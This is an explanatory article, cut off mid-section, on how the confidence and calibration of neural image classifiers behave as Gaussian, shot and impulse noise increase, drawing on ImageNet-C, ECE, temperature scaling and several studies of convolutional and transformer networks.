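# How confidence in neural image classifiers changes under increasing input noise

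## What a classifier reports and what noise does to an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nowadays it is nearly always a neural network. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as its confidence. Other systems act on that number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking if its camera network cannot confidently predict whether something blocks the road. In automated diagnosis, low confidence should send the case to a doctor.

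Both arrangements work only if the confidence drops when the label becomes unreliable. Noise, the random grain in a photograph taken in poor light, makes labels unreliable. Whether the confidence drops enough depends on how the network computes it and how the noise has changed the image.

### From pixels to a confidence

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. The network's layers turn the grid into one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

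$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The three exponentials, 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, add up to 11.212. Dividing each by that total gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted label is cat, the class with the largest share, and the confidence is that share, 0.66.

Because of that division, the shares sum to one whatever the photograph shows, so even a picture of a teapot has all its probability spread over cat, dog and fox. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three gives every class a very low score but leaves the output at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Low scores for every class might have been read as "none of these", but the output doesn't show them. The closest softmax comes to "cannot tell" is an equal share of $1/K$ for every class, and that output can't distinguish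 a blurry animal that could be any of the three from a sharp teapot.

A designer can add a none-of-the-above class, but then has to find training pictures for it. Classifiers without one often give high confidence on meaningless input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then tested them on pictures from a different dataset that belonged to none of the ten digit classes. Most of the methods they compared still gave high confidence.

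### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

Three kinds of noise recur in this research, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, trace each to something that happens in a camera. Gaussian noise can appear in low light. Its formula is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

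where $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel and $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The clip operation sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, since those are the limits of the brightness scale. $\sigma$ is the noise severity. Clipping has a side effect that is easy to overlook. At $\sigma = 0.38$ a pure white area comes out with an average brightness of about 0.85, because its values can only move down, and a pure black area averages about 0.15. The picture loses contrast as well as gaining grain.

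Shot noise, or Poisson noise, arises because light arrives as discrete photons. A sensor in effect counts them, and the count varies between exposures even when the scene stays still. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a network design meant to resist noise, defines shot noise as $\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{clip}(k_i/c)$ with $k_i \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x_i)$. One can think of $c$ as the average number of photons a full-brightness pixel collects, so a smaller $c$ means stronger noise. Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x_i/c}$. For a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, that is 0.09 when $c = 60$ and 0.41 when $c = 3$. Unlike Gaussian noise, shot noise depends on pixel brightness. Its standard deviation is larger for brighter pixels but smaller relative to their value.

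Impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can result from bit errors. It replaces a random fraction of the values with 0 or 1, each equally likely, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmarks behind most of the evidence about noise and confidence. ImageNet-C starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels each. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. The benchmark also has four extra corruptions for development, including speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels. Papers that use all 19 therefore test on 95 corrupted versions of the dataset. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes; its release page, *CIFAR-10-C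 and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes 10,000 test images at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is.

The five levels are only labels for parameter settings, and the settings differ between the two benchmarks. YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original benchmark code, lists them by image size:

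| Noise and parameter | Images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ | ImageNet size | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ | CIFAR size | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shot, $c$ (smaller is stronger) | ImageNet size | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Shot, $c$ (smaller is stronger) | CIFAR size | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
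| Impulse, fraction replaced | ImageNet size | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Impulse, fraction replaced | CIFAR size | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Gaussian noise at severity 5 on a CIFAR-size image is weaker per pixel than at severity 2 on an ImageNet-size image. The milder settings make sense because a network has fewer pixels over which to average out the noise in a small image, but "severity 5" may mean quite different amounts of damage in different papers.

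The same problem arises within a single benchmark. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs and measured how much each level changes the pixels, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels on which a lower value means a larger average squared error. From level 1 to level 5, PSNR falls from 22.3 to 10.6 dB for Gaussian noise and from 20.0 to 10.4 dB for impulse noise, but only from 28.1 to 24.4 dB for JPEG compression. Pixel error is also an imperfect guide to how hard an image has become to classify. Brightening at level 5 has a PSNR of 9.4 dB, lower than any of the three noise types, though a brightened photograph usually keeps its outlines. Becker and colleagues therefore use PSNR to describe the distortion and don't claim that it measures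 difficulty for a network.

Unlike the other corruptions, noise changes each pixel value independently and at random. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, fog adds a smooth haze, and JPEG compression discards fine detail by rule. All of these corruptions, including noise, are forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the images used to train or calibrate a network and those it processes in use. However, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to realistic shifts such as a change of scanner.

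An adversarial perturbation is a different thing again. It is a small change that an attacker computes for one particular network in order to make it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. With $f(x)$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the true one and $g$ for a corruption from a set $C$, robustness to corruption is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim C}\left[P\big(f(g(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

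and adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b} P\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

Random noise does not depend on which network receives the picture, and it rarely points in the direction in which that network is weakest. A network's robustness to random noise can therefore differ from its robustness to deliberate attacks. Attackers had already got around a defence called adversarial logit pairing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it still cut by 41% the rate at which small everyday disturbances flipped a network's predictions on one of their benchmarks.

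### Measuring whether confidence is right

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label and $\hat{p}$ for its confidence,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. A single prediction, such as "cat, 0.66", is either right or wrong and cannot be called miscalibrated on its own. A classifier is overconfident on a group when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its average confidence is below its accuracy.

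The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions in two bins.

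| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The lower bin holds 40% of the predictions and the upper bin holds 60%, so ECE $= 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.28$.

If all ten predictions go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.70, accuracy is 0.50, and ECE is 0.20. The classifier is the same, but the underconfidence of the low predictions now cancels part of the overconfidence of the high ones. Real studies use more bins, but they define them differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, whereas Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use 15 with equal numbers of predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues add that binning makes ECE sensitive to small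 test sets. ECE also drops the sign of each gap, so the separate averages are needed to tell whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Both occur on clean images. Guo and colleagues found a 110-layer network overconfident on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 16.5%. Hekler and colleagues found the newer ConvNeXt network underconfident on ImageNet, with an ECE of 9.4% at an accuracy of 86.2%.

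A worse defect of ECE is that a network can score a perfect zero while ignoring the image. If a ten-class network gives every class 0.1 and the test set has equally many images of each class, its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right one time in ten, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues note that returning the overall class frequencies for every image gives perfect calibration, but such predictions carry no information. An ECE therefore means little without an accuracy beside it.

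The Brier score avoids both problems. For one image it is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the truth, where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 for every other:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)^2$$

The score for a dataset is the mean over its images, and lower is better. (Some papers leave out the division by $K$, which multiplies every score by the number of classes.) The output of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 scores 0.06 if the animal is a cat and 0.34 if it is a dog. Equal probabilities would score 0.22 in both cases, so a confident mistake scores worse than an output that favors no class. The Brier score needs no bins, uses the probabilities of all classes, and is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Its drawback for studying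 noise is that it gets worse both when calibration gets worse and when the network becomes less able to tell classes apart, which is bound to happen once noise has destroyed part of the picture. Most careful studies report accuracy, ECE and a proper score together.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, so that the confidence becomes

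$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the cat's 0.66 becomes 0.50. The confidence approaches $1/K$ as $T$ approaches infinity and 1 as $T$ approaches zero. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the logits, so the predicted label stays the same. Engineers choose $T$ on held-out images by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the true label. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of that 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting only $T$. They assumed that the held-out images and the later test images come from the same distribution. Added noise breaks this assumption.

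### What confidence should do as noise grows

Noise creates doubt about a label in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the image itself. If noise has removed the details that distinguish a dog from a fox, no network could recover the correct label. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, and more training data can reduce it. For example, a network trained only on clean photographs may misclassify a noisy one in which any person would still recognise the dog.

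The proportions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty shift with severity. Part of the loss is clearly epistemic, because training can reduce it. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a standard network on images with Gaussian noise makes it more robust, even to corruptions other than noise. At the highest severity, the image itself can lose the information needed to classify it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Softmax confidence is a single number and does not separate the two sources of uncertainty. This may not matter for a decision about one image, because a wrong label does the same harm whichever source it came from.

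By the definition of calibration, a classifier's confidence should match its accuracy at every noise level. Ovadia and colleagues describe this ideal for shifted data in general. As accuracy falls, a model that was calibrated on clean images should stay calibrated by becoming less certain. If accuracy falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.60 at level 3 and 0.30 at level 5, average confidence should also be 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. A system could then use one fixed confidence threshold for abstention (declining to give a label) at any noise level. Matching averages are necessary but not sufficient, because overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others. Confidence also has to match accuracy among the high-confidence predictions and among the low-confidence ones. When noise has removed all information from the images, a classifier choosing among 1,000 equally common classes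 can do no better than being right once in a thousand, so its confidence should be 0.001.

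## How noise changes the scores inside the network

Noise can change a classifier's confidence only by changing the gaps between its logits. It can narrow these gaps or open a wide one in favour of the wrong class. Invented logits for the cat, dog and fox classifier show both effects.

| Photograph of a cat | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 3, 1 | cat | 0.99 |
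| Noisy, evidence weakened | 4, 3, 2.5 | cat | 0.63 |
| Noisy, evidence misleading | 2, 9, 1 | dog | 0.999 |

When the noise only weakens the evidence, the cat logit's lead over the dog logit shrinks from 5 to 1. The network still labels the image a cat, but its confidence drops to 0.63, which correctly indicates a problem with the image. In the misleading case, the noise happens to match patterns that raise the dog logit. The dog logit then leads by 7, more than the cat logit's lead on the clean photograph, so the confidence rises. A system that acts only when confidence is above 0.9 would therefore act on the incorrect dog label but not on the correct cat label.

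### A model with two classes and one measurement

A toy model makes this exact. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Each image consists of a single number $x$, and there are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The measurement is the class signal plus Gaussian noise:

$$x = y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class $+1$. In the ratio of the two normal densities the $x^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

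$$P(y = +1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x/\sigma^2}}$$

This is a two-class softmax with a gap of $2x/\sigma^2$ between the logits. The sign of $x$ determines the label, and the confidence increases with $|x|$.

The classifier that is optimal for $\sigma = 0.5$ has a logit gap of $8x$. It gives the right label unless the noise pushes $x$ across zero, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma) = \Phi(2) = 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its mean confidence is also 0.98, because its outputs are the true probabilities. The same classifier still has the gap $8x$ when it is tested on noisier measurements.

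| Test noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correct temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 64 |

As noise increases, accuracy falls towards 50%, while mean confidence hardly changes and rises beyond $\sigma = 1$. The classifier gives a confidence below 0.9 only when $x$ lies between about $-0.27$ and $0.27$. Stronger noise spreads the measurements more widely, so the share that falls in this range drops from 13% at $\sigma = 1$ to 10% at $\sigma = 2$ and 5% at $\sigma = 4$.

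Suppose an image of class $+1$ gives $x = -1.5$ at $\sigma = 2$. The classifier picks $-1$ with a confidence of 0.999994, but the correct probability for that label is 0.68, since a measurement of $-1.5$ is weak evidence when the noise is this strong. At $\sigma = 2$, about 22% of all measurements get a wrong label with a confidence above 0.99, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at $\sigma = 0.5$.

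In this model temperature scaling repairs the confidence completely. The right gap at test noise $\sigma$ is $2x/\sigma^2$, and the classifier's gap is $2x/\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is the noise it was built for. Dividing by

$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

turns one into the other. For $\sigma = 2$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ that is $4/0.25 = 16$, and with $T = 16$ the mean confidence drops to 0.69, equal to the accuracy. The ratio is one of variances, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the temperature. An engineer who fitted $T$ on held-out measurements at $\sigma = 0.5$ would get $T = 1$ and conclude that the classifier needs no correction.

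### Where real networks depart from the model

In the toy model, zero remains the best boundary between the classes at every noise level, so the labels are as good as they can be and only the confidence is wrong. A network trained on clean photographs also gives noisy images less accurate labels than it could, and temperature scaling doesn't change those labels. The noise passes through many layers before it reaches the logits, so doubling it in the pixels need not double it in the logits. The toy model's factor of 16 therefore shouldn't be applied to camera images.

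Some real networks learn a rule like the model's, which assigns each measurement to the nearer class mean. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) describes small networks trained on handwritten digits and similar simple images in which noise had replaced part of each picture. Even with 80% of every training image replaced, test accuracy stayed at about 70% or above, and under heavy noise the networks behaved like linear nearest-class-mean classifiers. These networks were trained on noisy images, so a network trained on clean photographs may not follow such a rule.

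The toy noise also averages to zero, whereas noise in a real network may push the features (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) of every image the same way. If every measurement in the toy model shifts by a constant 3 and $\sigma$ stays at 0.5, images of class $+1$ average 4 and those of class $-1$ average 2. Nearly every measurement is then positive, so nearly every image gets the label $+1$. Accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is almost 1. Moving the boundary from 0 to 3 would restore the accuracy completely.

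Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, tried a correction of this kind on CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text such as "a photo of a dog". They cut a batch of corrupted images into patches and reassembled the patches at random, which removed the objects but kept the corruption. They averaged the features of the scrambled images to estimate the shared shift, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the features of each test image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, averaged over 15 corruptions, rose from 59.0% to 61.6%. The gain is small, so either the shared shift causes a minor part of the accuracy loss or scrambled patches estimate it poorly.

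The theory in *Panda* is another one-dimensional Gaussian model, though it deals with accuracy and not with confidence. The class signal has variance 1, the corruption has variance $s^2$, and the label is the sign of their sum, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{s}$$

If an estimate of the shift has correlation $r$ with the actual shift, subtracting the best multiple of the estimate reduces $s$ to $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Even a good estimate leaves much of the noise in place. For example, when $s = 2$, an estimate with $r = 0.8$ reduces $s$ to 1.2 and raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.72.

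### ReLU networks far from the training data

In the toy model, confidence stays high because noise moves measurements far from the boundary. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general result of this type for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. These networks can also include convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

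Each ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is an affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

A different pattern of on and off units gives a different $V$ and $a$. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the network is affine within each region.

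Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Every region is convex, which means that a ray that has left it cannot come back. There are only finitely many regions, so from some distance on the ray must stay in a single one. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. The class with the steepest slope, $k^*$, eventually wins, and its confidence is

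$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} \exp\big(\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}\big)}$$

Every product $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so as $\alpha$ grows, each term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. With slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and no constants, changing only the picture's scale raises the confidence from 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.84 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

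Hein and colleagues assume only that no region of the network has two classes with identical rows in $V$. They call this condition very mild, and a trained network would be unlikely to violate it unless its output were constant. The result holds for every direction except a set with probability zero. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 10 only means $\alpha$ must be ten times larger.

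The problem lies in the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives every class a probability near $1/K$ when the input is far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far from the data. Normalisation layers can also change how scores behave far from the data because they bound the numbers inside a network, so *Exactness at Inference* (2026) restricts its claim about diverging outputs to regression networks without them.

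### Noise that stays within the pixel range

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Clipping keeps every pixel value at or below 1, so noise can at most double the vector length of a photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST but 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

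Even after the scaled images were clipped back to the pixel range, confidence remained above 95% in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. So a classifier can be very confident about meaningless input even when the pixel values are valid. These inputs look nothing like a noisy photograph, though. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, which produces a mostly white picture with dark specks.

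Noise images without the scaling are a fairer test. Hein and colleagues made them by shuffling training pixels or drawing uniform random values, then smoothed them and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

| Trained on | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on noise images | Equal shares, $1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
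| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Confidence was always lower on noise than on the test images, but still much higher than it should be for images with no object in them. When trained to give low confidence on such images, the same networks gave almost exactly $1/K$. The theorem therefore shows how a ReLU network can behave, but it predicts little about a photograph with camera noise, where the distance from the training data is limited and the direction matters more.

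### Why confidence often falls

Within the pixel range, many networks do become less confident as noise grows. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions, and reports that outputs tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training set, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 would drift towards a probability of 0.1 for every class.

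Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features. Trained weight matrices respond strongly only to the few directions that training images occupy. Features of a noisy image overlap less with those directions, so each multiplication by a weight matrix leaves a weaker signal, and the loss accumulates over the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the image. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the output nearly matched the label frequencies. They saw the same shrinkage in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

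Shrinking the features has an effect similar to raising the temperature. If the last layer had no biases, halving its input would halve every logit, exactly as $T = 2$ does. A network whose features shrink under noise therefore becomes less confident on noisy images, but not necessarily by the right amount, which has to be checked with measured calibration curves.

Kang and colleagues' results conflict less with the ReLU theorem than they seem to. Hein and colleagues let the length of the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues, in their theoretical analysis, keep it at 1 or below and study what happens when the input's direction is unfamiliar. Camera noise is closer to the bounded case.

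Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial changes made the features of an MNIST classifier larger and moved its outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face, the features and the predicted ages both grew as impulse noise increased. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that impulse noise imitates this texture. Blurring the same photographs made the features shrink. The age network is a regression model, but noise can also raise a classifier's logit if it resembles a pattern the classifier relies on, as in the example of the cat labelled dog.

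### Collapse onto a few labels

In an early study of how noise affects labels, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested three networks well known at the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, against five people on photographs from 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. All pictures were grey, with contrast reduced to 30%. The researchers added a random number to every pixel, with all values between $-w$ and $w$ equally likely, where $w$ is the noise width.

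| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |

Noise with a width of 0.1 is stronger than it sounds. Its standard deviation is 0.058, but the pictures use only 30% of the brightness scale, so it amounts to about 0.19 relative to the remaining contrast, close to level 3 of Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C.

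As the noise grew further, the wrong answers became concentrated in a few categories. At $w = 0.35$, AlexNet labelled 92.32% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 85.71%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.50% of them "dog". At $w = 0.6$ and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled almost every image "bottle". People still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. The favoured label differed between networks and between kinds of distortion, and it did not simply match the most frequent categories in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on label frequencies, which would have been a sensible response to an image with no signal.

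Although this seems to contradict the drift that Kang and colleagues found, Geirhos and colleagues analysed only the chosen categories, which don't reveal the probabilities behind them. A network that outputs 0.07 for bottle and 0.062 for each of the other 15 categories on every noisy image will always answer "bottle", even though its confidence is only 0.07 and its probabilities are nearly equal. A network that gives bottle 0.99 every time would produce the same labels. A system with a confidence threshold between 0.07 and 0.99 would abstain on every image from the first network and act on every image from the second.

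The collapse also occurs in networks much newer than AlexNet. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, ran corrupted CIFAR-10 images through two convolutional networks, a vision transformer (DeiT III) and CLIP. Averaged over the four, 21.5% of labels were wrong at level 1 of Gaussian noise and 49.2% at level 3. Severe noise often moved labels towards "frog", and blur towards "cat". As Gaussian noise became more severe, the labels became more concentrated. One of their examples suggests that this happens because a bird against a grainy background comes to look like a frog among plants.

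*Panda* helps show how much probability the favoured classes gain, which labels alone cannot. Deng and colleagues averaged CLIP's full softmax outputs over all test images and compared the result with the true class shares. If CLIP's probabilities had been drifting towards equal shares, the average would have stayed near 10% per class, even with every image labelled "frog". Instead, its distance from the true shares grew under all 15 corruptions. In CLIP, at least, the collapse therefore happens because the favoured classes gain substantial probability, rather than just winning near-ties.

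CLIP can strongly favour one label over another because of a small difference in similarity. It multiplies the similarity between image and text by 100 to get a logit, so a label with a similarity only 0.02 higher than another's receives $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability. *CLIPure* (2025) reports that most words had a similarity of about 0.15 to an image of pure noise, but a few had much higher or lower similarities.

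According to *Mint* (2025), CLIP's features for different images also become more alike as corruption gets stronger, whether or not the images belong to the same class, and accuracy falls as the differences shrink. In *Robust-GCD* (2026), a study of sorting unlabelled images into new classes, a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images carried Gaussian noise. This noise was more prominent than the object in the features of DINO, a network trained without labels. The nearest neighbour of every noisy image from a new class was another noisy image, compared with 25% expected by chance.

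*HOLE* (2025) reports a different effect in the clusters that CIFAR-10 images form in a late layer of a vision transformer. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128, but each still consisted mostly of one class, so the classes had split without merging. Noise therefore doesn't always mix the features of different classes, and a network can fail to recognize a class while its features still contain much of the information about it.

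These newer studies show that the collapse was not limited to AlexNet and other networks of its time. However, the networks they name date from 2022 or earlier, even when the study is from 2026. It is still unknown whether the collapse also occurs in classifiers released in 2025 and 2026, or how confident those classifiers would be in their highest-scoring label.

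## How far confidence falls compared with accuracy

As image quality falls, most classifiers lose confidence, but they lose accuracy faster. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured the ratio of the drop in confidence to the drop in accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained it on four collections of broad categories such as "dog" and "fungus", then applied 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images at all five severity levels. For each corruption, they interpolated between levels to find the point where accuracy had dropped by a set amount, and recorded how far mean confidence had dropped at that point.

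| Image collection | Accuracy lost (points) | Confidence lost (points) | Confidence lost per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | about 30 | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| Living-17 | about 32 | 19.0 | 0.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | about 39 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
| iNaturalist-25 | about 13 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The network started at 91.0% accuracy and 93.4% mean confidence on ImageNet-25. After the drops shown in the table, its accuracy was about 61% and its mean confidence about 75%. That confidence implies about 25 errors per 100 images, but the network made about 39.

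The network's confidence does respond to visible damage. Su and colleagues chose the accuracy losses to match those caused by sharp photographs of unfamiliar subtypes, such as kinds of dog missing from the training set. On ImageNet-25, those photographs lowered confidence by only 10.8 points, less than the corruptions did for the same loss of accuracy. However, the corruption figures are averages over only those corruptions whose five levels spanned the required loss. That included 14 of the 15 corruptions on ImageNet-25 but only three on iNaturalist-25, so the evidence for the last row of the table is limited.

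### Six networks on ImageNet-C

ResNet-50 dates from 2016, and newer networks behave differently. Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on all 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. Some had trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, while others had first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes, known as ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k.

| Network | Design | Earlier training on the larger collection | ECE as severity rises |
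|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | no | rises |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer | no | rises |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | yes | rises |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | yes, by filling in hidden parts of images | falls |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | yes, by filling in hidden parts of images | falls |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | yes | falls |

On clean images, the more accurate networks were worse calibrated. ViT was less accurate than ConvNeXt (81.8% against 86.2%), but its ECE was also lower (0.038 against 0.094). *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had suggested the opposite, that further gains in accuracy would continue to benefit calibration. It also found that larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images and better calibrated under distribution shift, and this finding fits the newer results quite well.

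ResNet, Swin and ViT grew more overconfident with each level of corruption, so their expected calibration error (ECE) rose steadily. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as severity rose, even though they also made more mistakes. At severe levels, BEiT and EVA were close to calibrated or slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident.

### Why a falling ECE need not mean better judgement

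ECE can fall even when a network's confidence has become no better a guide to whether its labels are correct, as an invented example of two networks shows. Both networks have the same accuracy at every noise level, and both lose half a point of confidence for each point of accuracy lost. They differ only in their starting confidence, which is 0.02 above accuracy in the older network and 0.10 below it in the newer one. For simplicity, the example assumes that all bins err in the same direction, so ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

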